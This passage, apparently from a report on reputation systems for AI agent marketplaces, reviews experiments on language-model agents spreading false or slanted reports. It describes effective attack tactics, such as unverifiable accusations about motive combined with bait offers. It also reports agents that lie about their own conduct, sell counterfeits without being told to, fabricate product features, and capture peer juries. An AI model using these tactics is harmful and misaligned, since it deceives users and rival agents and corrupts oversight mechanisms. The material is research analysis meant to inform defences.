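Requiring proof of purchase deters false reviews less when the purchase is cheap. Mayzlin and colleagues found people offering to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5 each, so six would cost $30. If each reviewer first had to book a $100 room, the total would be $630. A short translation might cost only $5, so requiring a purchase would add $50 to the price of ten false ratings of Birch. In the earlier two-translator example, that would cut Cedar's profit from the attack from $95 to $45. An agent registry that requires proof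 of payment would therefore make badmouthing more expensive but not necessarily unprofitable, unless the registry's operator also knew who was paying.

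## Experiments in which AI agents spread false or slanted reports

A language-model agent that has hired Birch can describe the job in its own words, leave out details, or not report it at all. Researchers have tested how such reports affect cooperation among agents with little reason to lie and in groups that include attackers.

### Gossip among agents with little reason to lie

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a reputation system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Some agents initially preferred the group's welfare and others their own. After two agents met, each judged how satisfied it was with the other's behaviour and decided whether to gossip about that behaviour. A listener used the gossip and any opinion it already had of the target to write a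 short new opinion and give a score from −1 to 1. A language model made all these judgements, so no fixed formula determined how far a complaint lowered a score.

Agents also used reputations to choose their partners. After hearing gossip about an agent it had already dealt with, a listener could end their connection, but it could not connect with an agent it had never met. So slander could immediately lose Birch a client, while praise could win Cedar a new client only after the two had met.

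The researchers used three games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Loiseau's lectures, where an agent earns most by cheating a partner that cooperates. In the second, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a partner who could break their agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table gives average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

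| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents kept opinions of the partners they had met. An agent in a group of 20 can learn a lot from its own dealings, so this small effect doesn't show that gossip would matter little to a client that has just entered a large marketplace and can't learn much that way.

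Sentiment-analysis software classified about 90% of the gossip in the energy game as positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip. But most agents joined the programme, so an honest gossiper would have had mainly good news to pass on. The game also gave no agent a direct reward for damaging another's reputation. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent would speak well of a competitor.

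### A donation game that depends on honest messages

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN, their network of agents that broadcast judgements of one another, in a game where a donor decides whether to give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. The two agents then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so agents can't rely on their own past dealings with a partner, and a recipient can't return the favour. A donor therefore gains from giving only if doing so earns it a reputation that persuades others to give to it.

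Only the donor and the recipient see the donor's choice. The recipient then sends everyone a message in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism.

Suppose that recipients always tell the truth, and that donors give to everyone except agents reported for refusing to give. An agent that always gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. The agent's total is

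−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

An agent that refuses saves c but never receives another gift, so its total is 0. Giving is therefore worthwhile when γb ≥ c, which means the discount factor γ must be at least c/b. The researchers set c to 1 and b to 5, so the threshold is 0.2. An agent that always gives earns a total of 2 when the discount factor is 0.5, but loses about 0.5 when it is 0.1.

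DeepSeek-V3.1 followed this pattern closely in its reasoning mode. It never gave at a discount factor of 0.1, gave 80% of the time at 0.5, and always gave at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini gave every time even at 0.1, where giving loses money. Payments for honest reports would probably affect DeepSeek-V3.1 more than GPT-4o Mini.

Cooperation collapses if the messages no longer depend on what donors do, because a donor that gives then gets the same reputation as one that refuses, so it gives up 1 and gains nothing. In the theory, recipients also have only a weak reason to be honest, since a recipient gets the same payoff whether it lies or tells the truth. If it gained even slightly from the donor's bad reputation, as Cedar would from Birch's, it would do better to lie.

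Suppose that under these rules one gift in ten leads to a false accusation, and an accused agent never receives another gift and stops giving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected total for an agent that starts out giving falls from 198 to 29, even if all the donors it meets keep giving to unaccused recipients. Giving still yields a higher total than refusing, so false accusations can take away most of an honest agent's gains long before they remove its reason to cooperate.

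The main experiment used nine agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and eight models. The instructions described an endless game, but the researchers stopped it after 36 rounds. They also replaced the written messages with a 1 or a 0. In one version the agents had agreed that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, and in the other the digits had no agreed meaning. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

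| Model | No gossip | Written messages | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
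| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |

Written messages increased giving for every model, and for four models they increased it more than a signal with an agreed meaning did. One likely reason is that a sentence can explain what the donor did and why others should care. A badmouther has the same advantage, because readers already understand harsh criticism as a warning.

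Gossip also helped in a simulated shop with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode supplied high-quality goods 99% of the time when buyers could publish reviews, up from 11% without reviews. But when agents in the donation game knew which round would be the last, the four reasoning models almost never gave, even with gossip. A bad reputation can't hurt an agent after the final round, so the agent has no reason to give in that round, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round.

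Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never gave and never sent messages. The reasoning models criticised it in 92.2% of encounters, and the other agents gave to it much less often than to one another. The researchers conclude that ALIGN resists gossipers who collude, because agents gradually shun persistent defectors and can check public messages against their own experience.

A more careful attacker could avoid both defences. An attacker that refuses to give exposes itself to a new witness each time, but Cedar's allies could treat every partner well and lie only about Birch. When no pair meets twice, an agent's own experience can show that a reporter lied about the agent or about someone it has already met, but it can't confirm an accusation against the agent's next partner.

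### Lies in a market with a public ledger

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) placed attackers in a market where agents could check trades against a public ledger. The market had 18 honest agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3 and told to maximise their own gains. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, so an agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each good it needed finished the round 4 ahead.

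Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours. A partner could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Agents could send private messages to neighbours and public messages to everyone, and each agent kept a record of its dealings with every partner.

The researchers first tested eight sets of rules against simple programs that always cheated in trades but did not spread false reports. Four of these programs joined at round 51, four at round 101 and eight at round 151. The table shows the honest agents' average gains, added up over the rounds.

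| Rules added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, before any cheats joined | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change neighbours | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

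A public reputation score produced lower gains than communication alone. Every agent started with a score of 1. After each trade, the system multiplied the old score by 0.9 and added 0.1 if the trade had succeeded. A single act of cheating therefore lowered a perfect score only to 0.9. The system calculated the scores from trades, so an attacker couldn't lower an honest agent's score with false statements.

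Under the complaint rules, an agent paid 1 to accuse another of cheating, and an adjudicator checked the accusation against the ledger. A guilty agent paid 5, of which the victim received 3. If the complaint was false or invalid, the accuser paid a further 2. A successful complaint therefore earned 2 and a failed one cost 3, so complaining was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from complaining, so cheats rarely faced a complaint.

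These results don't show how well either set of rules would cope with badmouthing, because no agent was trying to badmouth others. Both sets also did worse than communication alone in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived, so a failure to deal with cheats can't fully explain the low totals.

Mediation did best. Two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program, and if both did so, neither could cheat. The researchers then tested attackers that lied, but only in the market with mediation. These attackers still cheated in every trade, but DeepSeek-V3, instructed to reduce the honest agents' gains, now wrote their messages and decided how they voted on the mediator's rules.

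Ng and Shen wrote six versions of the attackers' instructions, revising them in light of what had failed. They compared the honest agents' gains under each version with the 1,556 earned when the attackers were simple cheats:

| Version | Main tactic | Change in honest agents' gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic sabotage | +14.0% |
| 2 | Generic lies | −4.3% |
| 3 | Lies that refer to real trades | −6.7% |
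| 4 | Attacks on the best-connected agents | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lies to both partners in a trading pair | −2.4% |
| 6 | Unverifiable claims about real trades, plus bait offers | −13.3% |

Generic lies had little effect because the honest agents trusted the ledger over claims they couldn't verify. In the sixth version, an attacker mentioned a real trade between two honest agents, then told one of them that the other had bad motives, such as saving its best rates for someone else. The recipient could confirm that the trade had happened, but the ledger couldn't show whether the claim about motives was true.

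In the translation marketplace, a similar message might tell a client that Birch delivered its last job on time but saves its most careful work for larger companies. The client could confirm the on-time delivery in the delivery log, which might make the claim about larger companies more believable.

The attackers sent 1,099 of these private messages over 150 rounds. Between rounds 51 and 100, with four attackers among 22 agents, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made when the attackers were simple cheats. The honest agents still made a profit in every round, and the market recovered within 10 to 20 rounds after each group of attackers joined.

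Honest trade fell sharply even though agents could use a mediator that ruled out cheating. If an agent believes the accusation that its partner offers better rates to others, it may hold out for a better rate or look for another partner, even if it is certain the goods will arrive.

People in the gossip experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues gave weight to comments even when they could see the record. The agents in this market seem to have used the record better against false claims it could disprove, though the two experiments are too different to compare directly. The record helped much less against accusations about motive.

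The experiment can't show how much of the damage the messages caused, because the attackers also made 766 bait offers in the same run. These offers looked attractive but led honest agents to waste goods and attention on trades the attackers would never honour. Either tactic could have reduced trade between honest agents, and Ng and Shen didn't test the sixth version without the bait.

They also ran each version only once, with one model. The first version raised the honest agents' gains by 14.0%, while the sixth lowered them by 13.3%. The researchers suggest that the attackers in the first version helped by adding liquidity to the market. But ordinary variation between runs could account for part of either figure, and measuring that variation would require repeat runs.

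The 13.3% also doesn't measure the total harm from attackers, because the comparison market already contained cheats. The experiment doesn't show how much mediation protected against lies, because the researchers never tried the six versions in a market without mediation.

The attackers had orders to do harm and gained nothing for themselves, so they would attack regardless of what they lost by it or who picked up the lost trade. The experiment shows what kinds of false report can do damage, but not whether a profit-seeking agent would choose to make them.

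### Whether agents badmouth without being told to

Zhu and colleagues give one example of an agent making a false accusation without being told to lie. A donor called Jack gave to a recipient called Kate, an agent running on Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Kate then told the whole group that Jack had refused, and advised others not to give to him until he changed his behaviour. Kate's instructions were to choose the message that would maximise its own long-term payoff.

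The accusation may have been a mistake, though it would harm Jack as much as a deliberate one. Kate had no obvious way to gain from it, since the two agents would never meet again and Jack wasn't a competitor. In another example from the same set, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite error and thanked Jack for a gift he had refused to give. A model that confuses what happened could produce either message.

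These examples don't show how often such errors occur. Zhu and colleagues note that cooperation stayed high even though agents could send untruthful messages. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 had the lowest giving rates of the eight models with written messages, at 60% and 69%. False messages may have contributed to these low rates, or weaker reasoning may have caused both the false messages and the low rates.

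When donors could also report on their own behaviour, some models lied for their own advantage without being told to be dishonest. The table shows how often donors gave and how often they reported their choice truthfully.

| Model | Gave | Reported truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 73% | 88% |
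| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 36% |

One Qwen3 donor refused to give but claimed it had. In its written reasoning, it expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, but thought other agents might not know which report to believe. This is closer to ballot stuffing than to badmouthing, because the donor was trying to protect its own reputation. However, the lie also cast doubt on an honest recipient's complaint.

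The strategy failed, and Qwen3 agents earned nothing in this version, compared with an average total of 10.7 when only recipients could report. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and o4-mini were honest in this setting without being told to be. Whether an agent lies about itself seems to depend heavily on the model, and the same may be true of lies about others.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would exploit a reputation system unprompted. Its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Sellers could advertise either product as high quality, and buyers learned the real quality only after paying. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from selling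 a low-quality product as high quality, which left the buyer $4 worse off.

The sellers' instructions were to maximise profit over ten rounds. Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them and measured how often their answers showed an intention to exploit each of five weaknesses, which they took from Kerr and Cohen's work on cheating sellers:

- cheating near the end: 100%
- returning under a new identity: 63.4%
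- cheating early, before buyers have much information: 43.4%
- building a reputation on cheap goods and cheating on expensive ones: 23.2%
- taking advantage of the delay before new ratings appear: 16.2%

All five are tactics for a seller that cheats its own buyers. None involves falsely rating rivals, which sellers couldn't do because only buyers could rate.

Sellers also had no reason to want their rivals to lose customers. The buyers had $600 between them in each round and bought every product on sale. If Cedar can already sell everything it makes, it gains nothing when a client leaves Birch. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-4o sellers would badmouth a competitor for profit.

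Stated intentions are also different from actions, and a question about a weakness may suggest exploiting it. In runs with reputation alone, sellers passed off low-quality products as high quality, without instructions to do so, in an average of 45.8 of 357.0 sales per run, or about 13%. Lei and colleagues calculate that a seller interested only in profit would have cheated on every sale, because ratings had no effect on whether products sold.

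The researchers then let sellers guarantee a product advertised as high quality by putting up an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. A seller that cheated and was challenged lost $2 on the sale instead of earning $6. Cheating therefore earns less on average than the $4 from an honest sale if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

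With guarantees, counterfeit sales fell to 14.0 per run, or about 3% of all sales. Total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. The benefit was less consistent when the researchers let sellers communicate and sent them messages about financial pressure. In a simulated price war, sellers made 8.0 counterfeit sales per run with guarantees and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

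In runs without guarantees, those pressure tests also had far fewer counterfeits than the main experiment, between 7.4 and 9.8 per run compared with 45.8. Something other than the guarantee evidently changed the sellers' behaviour. It may have been the chance to communicate, but the tests changed more than one thing.

A marketplace could use a similar deposit to discourage false complaints, though Lei and colleagues tested deposits only on sellers' claims about their own goods. If Cedar's ally had to stake $8 on the claim that Birch delivered late, the marketplace could check the delivery log, but the log couldn't show whether Birch takes less care over small clients. Deposits would therefore work best against lies that can be checked, which did little harm in Ng and Shen's market, and attackers could still make accusations about motive.

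None of these four experiments directly tests whether an agent will badmouth a rival for its own benefit without being told to. RepuNet and ALIGN let agents criticise one another, but the agents had little to gain from a false accusation. Ng and Shen instructed their attackers to do harm, and TruthMarketTwin gave sellers no way to rate their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations come closer to testing this, because their agents competed and some filed false reports that removed a rival.

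A direct test would need sellers that compete for a limited number of buyers, know how well their rivals perform, and can publish reports about them. Researchers could compare a market in which a seller picks up its rival's lost customers with one in which it doesn't. More false complaints in the first market would be evidence of badmouthing for profit, while equal rates would make confusion the more likely cause. The test should also count selective reporting.

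## Experiments with checks on reports: complaints, juries and weighted reporters

Suppose Cedar's allies send the translation marketplace three complaints about Birch. In the first, they falsely claim that Birch delivered a manual late. In the second, they list two deliveries that were late but leave out thirty-eight that were on time. In the third, they claim that Birch takes less care over small clients. Before acting, the marketplace can look for a record of the event, ask other agents to judge the complaint, or consider how far to trust the reporter. Researchers have tried all three checks with language-model agents, but seldom against reporters trying to harm a rival.

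### Checking a complaint against a record

For *Guardrails Between Agents*, David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin built CoordX World, a simulated town of ten agents that all ran on the same Grok model. The agents could talk, work and vote, and also punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. In one experiment, a victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere in town, and the offender was penalized as soon as a report was proven.

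In one version, every action left a signed entry in a record, and a complaint succeeded if the system found the matching entry. Of 39 complaints, 36 (92%) succeeded, and the other three matched no crime. In the other version, proof depended on witnesses, and 21 of 50 complaints (42%) succeeded.

The 42% is a poor measure of how reliable agents are as witnesses. When a complaint matched a real crime, the program upheld it with a fixed probability, which the researchers took from how often police in New South Wales bring legal action for that crime. The probability was 48.6% for intimidation, the most common crime in the town, and only 6.5% for arson. The comparison therefore shows how many true complaints fail when proof is scarce, but not how many false ones would succeed if agents had to decide whether to believe a witness.

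Even with the record, most crimes went unpunished, because agents reported only about one in three. The researchers estimated that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a complaint was proven. If a third of the crimes lead to a complaint and every complaint succeeds, the expected loss is about 69 points, so intimidation still brings a net gain. When the witness probabilities are included, the expected loss falls to about 34 points.

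Agents committed 118 crimes in the version with the record and 154 in the version without it. The record may not explain the difference, because the researchers also told the agents in the version with the record that a reported crime was always proven.

Honest complainants also risked retaliation. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, compared with 57 proven complaints. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the town's crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". Anchor attacked other agents often, so some of the 32 crimes might have happened anyway. But in its written reasoning it treated a complaint as more conflict, not as a setback, and penalties didn't stop it. Offenders typically committed their next crime within one game hour of a penalty. A marketplace could hide complainants' names, but a translator can often tell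 who complained from the job the complaint is about.

### Who keeps the record

Records are unreliable when a dishonest party keeps them. In another CoordX experiment, the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform, kept the only log and ruled on complaints. When the host was honest, no agent committed a crime. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed a false complaint against another organisation's agent every four game hours. Over five runs, it rejected all 42 complaints against its agents and upheld all 55 of its own false ones.

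The researchers then replaced the host's log with a shared record, and each organisation kept and checked its own copy. A complaint succeeded only if the organisations that did not own the accused agent could find the signed entry for the crime. The same 55 false complaints all failed. There were no false convictions in ten runs, although the host filed false complaints in only five of them.

These results follow from the rules of the experiment, because the researchers scripted the host's cheating and the shared record gave the host no power to decide its own cases. The runs confirm that the software worked as designed. However, the agents had no tools for attacking the record, and the researchers didn't test what happens when two organisations lie together about the third. Two of the three researchers had designed the underlying protocol, and all three had designed its rule system. To limit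 bias, they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

The agents' responses were unscripted. Under the cheating host, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. A marketplace operator that rules dishonestly on complaints may therefore meet little resistance from the agents it harms.

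A trustworthy delivery log would disprove the false complaint about Birch's manual. It would also confirm the two late deliveries, and a selective complaint may do more damage once the marketplace has confirmed it. The log doesn't record how carefully Birch treats small clients. *Guardrails Between Agents* acknowledges the same limit, since its rules can block a forbidden action but can't judge whether a permitted message misleads its readers. If the marketplace ignored every claim that the log doesn't confirm, it would also dismiss an honest client who had noticed that Birch really was careless with small jobs.

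The marketplace also needs a copy of the work from before the complaint. If Birch "corrects" a good translation in response to a false complaint, anyone who checks the new version will find a real error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how language-model agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In its tests, the agent can't reach the evidence that would refute the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The experimenters record whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it alters the work. They then run a fixed series of events that succeeds with the original work and fails with the damaged version.

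### Asking other agents to judge

A log can show when Birch delivered a translated lease but not whether Birch mistranslated clause 12. Other agents could compare the translation with the original and vote on whether it is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, tested juries of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents, most running on Gemini 4 models, worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. Agents added proofs to a shared library and could review one another's work and impose sanctions. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

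Without these powers, between 44% and 50% of the proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without sanctioning any honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. But when a dishonest coalition made up around half of the system, it could take over juries of peers and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

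The jurors in this system had unusually good evidence, since software can determine whether a Lean proof is valid. This evidence protects the accused only if the jurors use it, and a coalition can ignore it and vote to expel someone anyway.

The arithmetic of random selection helps explain why a coalition of about half is so dangerous. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) considers a jury of n members drawn at random from a pool in which a share p coordinate their votes. If p is below one half, the chance that they hold a majority of the seats is at most

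exp[−2n(½ − p)²].

With 10% colluders and a jury of 21, the bound is about 0.1%. As p approaches one half, the exponent approaches zero and the bound no longer rules anything out. The exact chances for a pool of 100 agents show the same pattern:

| Colluders among 100 agents | Majority on a jury of 5 | Majority on a jury of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 30 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 31% | 15% |
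| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 69% | 85% |

A larger jury protects Birch only while colluders are a minority of the pool. Once they are a majority, it makes a false conviction more likely. Repeated complaints also help the attacker. With 30 colluders and juries of five, a single false complaint has a 16% chance of reaching a jury that colluders control, but the chance that at least one of ten separate complaints will is 82%. The marketplace would have to stop Cedar's allies from repeating the same accusation in different words. If new accounts are free, Cedar's operator can also fill the pool with its own jurors.

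A police jury keeps such accounts out, but it gives a few agents, and whoever appoints them, the power to convict. If Cedar's operator appoints them, Birch is in the same position as the agents under CoordX World's cheating host.

Honest jurors can also make the same mistake as each other. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies how to combine scores from several language models, puts the typical correlation between such judges at 0.3 to 0.7, even when each runs on a different model. The paper attributes this to overlapping training data. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, averaging n of them is as precise as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, a jury of 21 is as precise as 1.9 independent judges. A well-written false complaint that convinces one juror will therefore probably convince many others, even without collusion.

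Unlike a simple search of the log, jurors who see Birch's whole history can notice that two late deliveries out of forty is a good record and decide that the complaint is misleading. They can do this only if the marketplace shows them the other thirty-eight jobs, because Cedar's allies won't mention them.

Jurors have little to examine when a claim is about motive. They could compare Birch's translations for small and large clients to see whether the quality differs, but that wouldn't show why. If they must choose between guilty and innocent without evidence of motive, they will be judging how plausible the story sounds, and models with similar training may agree on that for no good reason. A third verdict, "not proven", would let them avoid convicting Birch without calling the complainant a liar. The DeepMind experiment concerned proofs, so its success rate can't show how juries would handle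 accusations about motive.

### Giving reporters different weights

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a system that learns how much to trust each member of a team of agents. The team answers a series of questions, and every agent starts with a credibility score, typically 0.5. After each question, the team receives a reward between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the answer and updates its credibility:

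new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. When agents work separately, the system can calculate a contribution by checking how the reward changes when it adds that agent's answer to every possible combination of the others. This takes too many calculations when agents talk to each other, so another language model reads their conversation and estimates the contributions instead.

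Suppose η is 0.2, an attacker and an honest agent both start with a credibility score of 0.5, and the team gets a reward of −1 for a bad answer. If the attacker contributed 0.5 to the answer and the honest agent contributed 0.1, the attacker's score drops to 0.45 and the honest agent's to 0.49. After ten such answers, their scores are 0.17 and 0.41. The honest agent loses credibility because it shares the blame for the team's failures, but the system ends up giving it more than twice the attacker's weight.

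The main experiments used teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to introduce subtle errors. A coordinating model received the agents' credibility scores when it combined their answers. On a set of maths problems, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 agents, and from 23% to about 42% for Llama 3.2 agents, which used a different communication pattern. Most other tests also showed gains, but in one test of research questions, Mistral agents did 7 percentage points worse with the scores. All three models were small and well behind current ones.

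The system could cope with a dishonest majority because GPT-4o mini, which was outside the team, graded the answers. Older numeric filters compare reporters only with one another and have no outside grader, so an attacking majority can defeat them. A marketplace could similarly check a complaint about delivery times against the log, but it has no such check for complaints about motive.

If this update rule were applied to reports about Birch, a reporter's score would also recover quickly after a lie. If each report moves the score by 10%, an accurate report nearly cancels a false one, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Cedar's ally could alternate accurate reports about other translators with lies about Birch, and after ten of each its score would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45.

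Selective reporting would raise the ally's credibility score, because the two late deliveries in its complaint did happen. An accusation about motive wouldn't change the score, but it would be more persuasive because of the credibility the ally had earned on claims the marketplace could check. The marketplace could score the two kinds of claim separately. It would never learn whom to believe about motive, but a good record on delivery times wouldn't make such an accusation more persuasive.

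This protection also discounts complaints from honest newcomers. A complaint from a client with a starting score of 0.5 counts half as much as one from a reporter with a perfect score, even if it is serious and true.

### Charging for complaints and allowing for mistakes

The marketplace could also charge reporters when a complaint fails, as Ng and Shen did with a filing fee and a fine, or require a deposit like the one Lei and colleagues tested on sellers' claims. Either measure would also deter honest clients who lack proof, and it would cost a selective reporter nothing if all their complaints are true.

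Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, charged the seller instead, but allowed for some complaints being wrong. In their simulated market, 30 competing language-model agents wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, these sellers invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. The marketplace couldn't check the features, and its only information was the number of buyers who complained. Some misled buyers complained, but about 5% of satisfied buyers also complained by mistake.

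After each round, the marketplace lowered a seller's reputation r, which ran from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ was 7.5%, half as high again as the rate of mistaken complaints, so a seller with fewer complaints than that lost nothing. The factor λ, about 3.6, made penalties harsher for sellers with good reputations. The researchers assumed that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so complain less often when it misleads them.

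Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints, 96% under the beta score, and 89% when the researchers removed the threshold from their rule. The full rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with each of the four models the researchers tested.

The false complaints in these tests were buyers' random mistakes, not attacks by rivals, but the formula suggests how badmouthing would work. Suppose Birch does 200 jobs in a round and receives 10 mistaken complaints. The threshold is 15, so Cedar's allies can add 5 complaints before any more would hurt Birch. A new translator with 20 jobs and one mistaken complaint crosses the threshold after one more false complaint. For the same number of complaints above the threshold, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a translator with a perfect reputation as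 for one with a reputation of zero. The larger penalty compensates for buyers who trust a good seller too much to complain, but Cedar's allies have no such trust, so their complaints do the most harm to the best translators.

The rule handles selective reporting better because it measures complaints as a share of all sales. If a client has twenty jobs done by Birch and complains about the two bad ones, the complaint rate is 10% whether or not the client praises the other eighteen. The same silence lowered Birch's beta score from 0.86 to 0.25. However, the content of a complaint does not affect the rate, so a complaint alleging an invented motive counts as much as one about a proven failure.

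The threshold also means that the marketplace disregards a few honest complaints. Yang and colleagues calculated what would happen if a perfectly rational seller lied just enough to stay below it. With 5% mistaken complaints, this seller would mislead about 2.3% of buyers. With 20%, the marketplace would have to raise the threshold to protect honest sellers, and the seller would mislead 12.5% of buyers. An attack on Birch alone wouldn't raise the threshold, because the marketplace estimates the rate of mistakes from the sellers with the fewest complaints. False complaints against most sellers could raise it, giving dishonest sellers more room to cheat.

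Penalties alone did little to change what the sellers wrote. Sellers became much more honest only when the researchers added a short note for any seller whose reputation had fallen in a round, telling it to reconsider whatever might have caused the loss. The note did not mention honesty. When sellers kept the lesson in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. The note had no such effect on sellers whose reputation never fell, because they never saw it, and a general reminder sent at the same times made almost no difference. Fines for false complaints may likewise fail to restrain a badmouthing agent unless its operator gives it a way to connect the fine with the report that caused it.

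## Evidence from deployed agent registries, review sites and incidents

Researchers built all the agent markets described so far. Since January 2026, anyone has also been able to list or rate an AI agent in a public registry. It follows ERC-8004, the standard that De Rossi and colleagues first drafted in August 2025.

### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 keeps its data on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so no single company controls it and nobody can delete an old entry. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. A reputation registry stores ratings. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but by mid-May 2026 nobody had deployed one on the three busiest blockchains.

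A rating consists of a number, up to two short tags such as "uptime" or "quality", and an optional link to a file with more detail. The reporter can later withdraw a rating, and anyone can attach a reply, so Birch's operator could answer a false report in public. But replies don't affect the average that the registry calculates, so an agent that looks only at the average will miss them.

The rules on who may rate an agent have changed. In the 2025 drafts, an agent gave a client permission to rate it by accepting the client's task. A seller could give this permission to its own accounts. De Rossi and colleagues warned that the rule only partly prevented spam, because attackers could still inflate the reputations of fake agents.

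The permission rule offered more protection against badmouthing. Cedar's allies could have rated Birch only after Birch had accepted a job from them. But agents didn't have to give permission, so a careless translator could have taken jobs and prevented its clients from complaining. In the public discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, one participant proposed dropping the rule because it discouraged feedback without solving the Sybil problem. The version now in use has no such rule, and any account can rate an agent except the agent's owner and authorised operators.

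The current version also no longer limits ratings to a range of 0 to 100. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, code and notes for developers, gives examples of what the number can now represent: a rating of 87 out of 100, a trading loss of 3.2%, revenues of $560 or a response time of 560 milliseconds. The registry's built-in summary is the plain mean of the records the relying agent selects.

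Mixing these scales can damage a score even when every report is honest. Suppose Birch has four ratings of 95, and a client adds a true report that Birch's service is reachable, which the standard records as 1 for yes. A relying agent that averages all five records gets 76, about the same as if the client had sent a false rating of 0. If the client instead reported a response time of 560 milliseconds, the average would rise to 188, and a slower response would raise it further.

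The relying agent can avoid some of this by selecting only records that share a tag, but reporters don't use tags consistently. On Ethereum, for example, some reporters use the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.

### What the registry contained by May 2026

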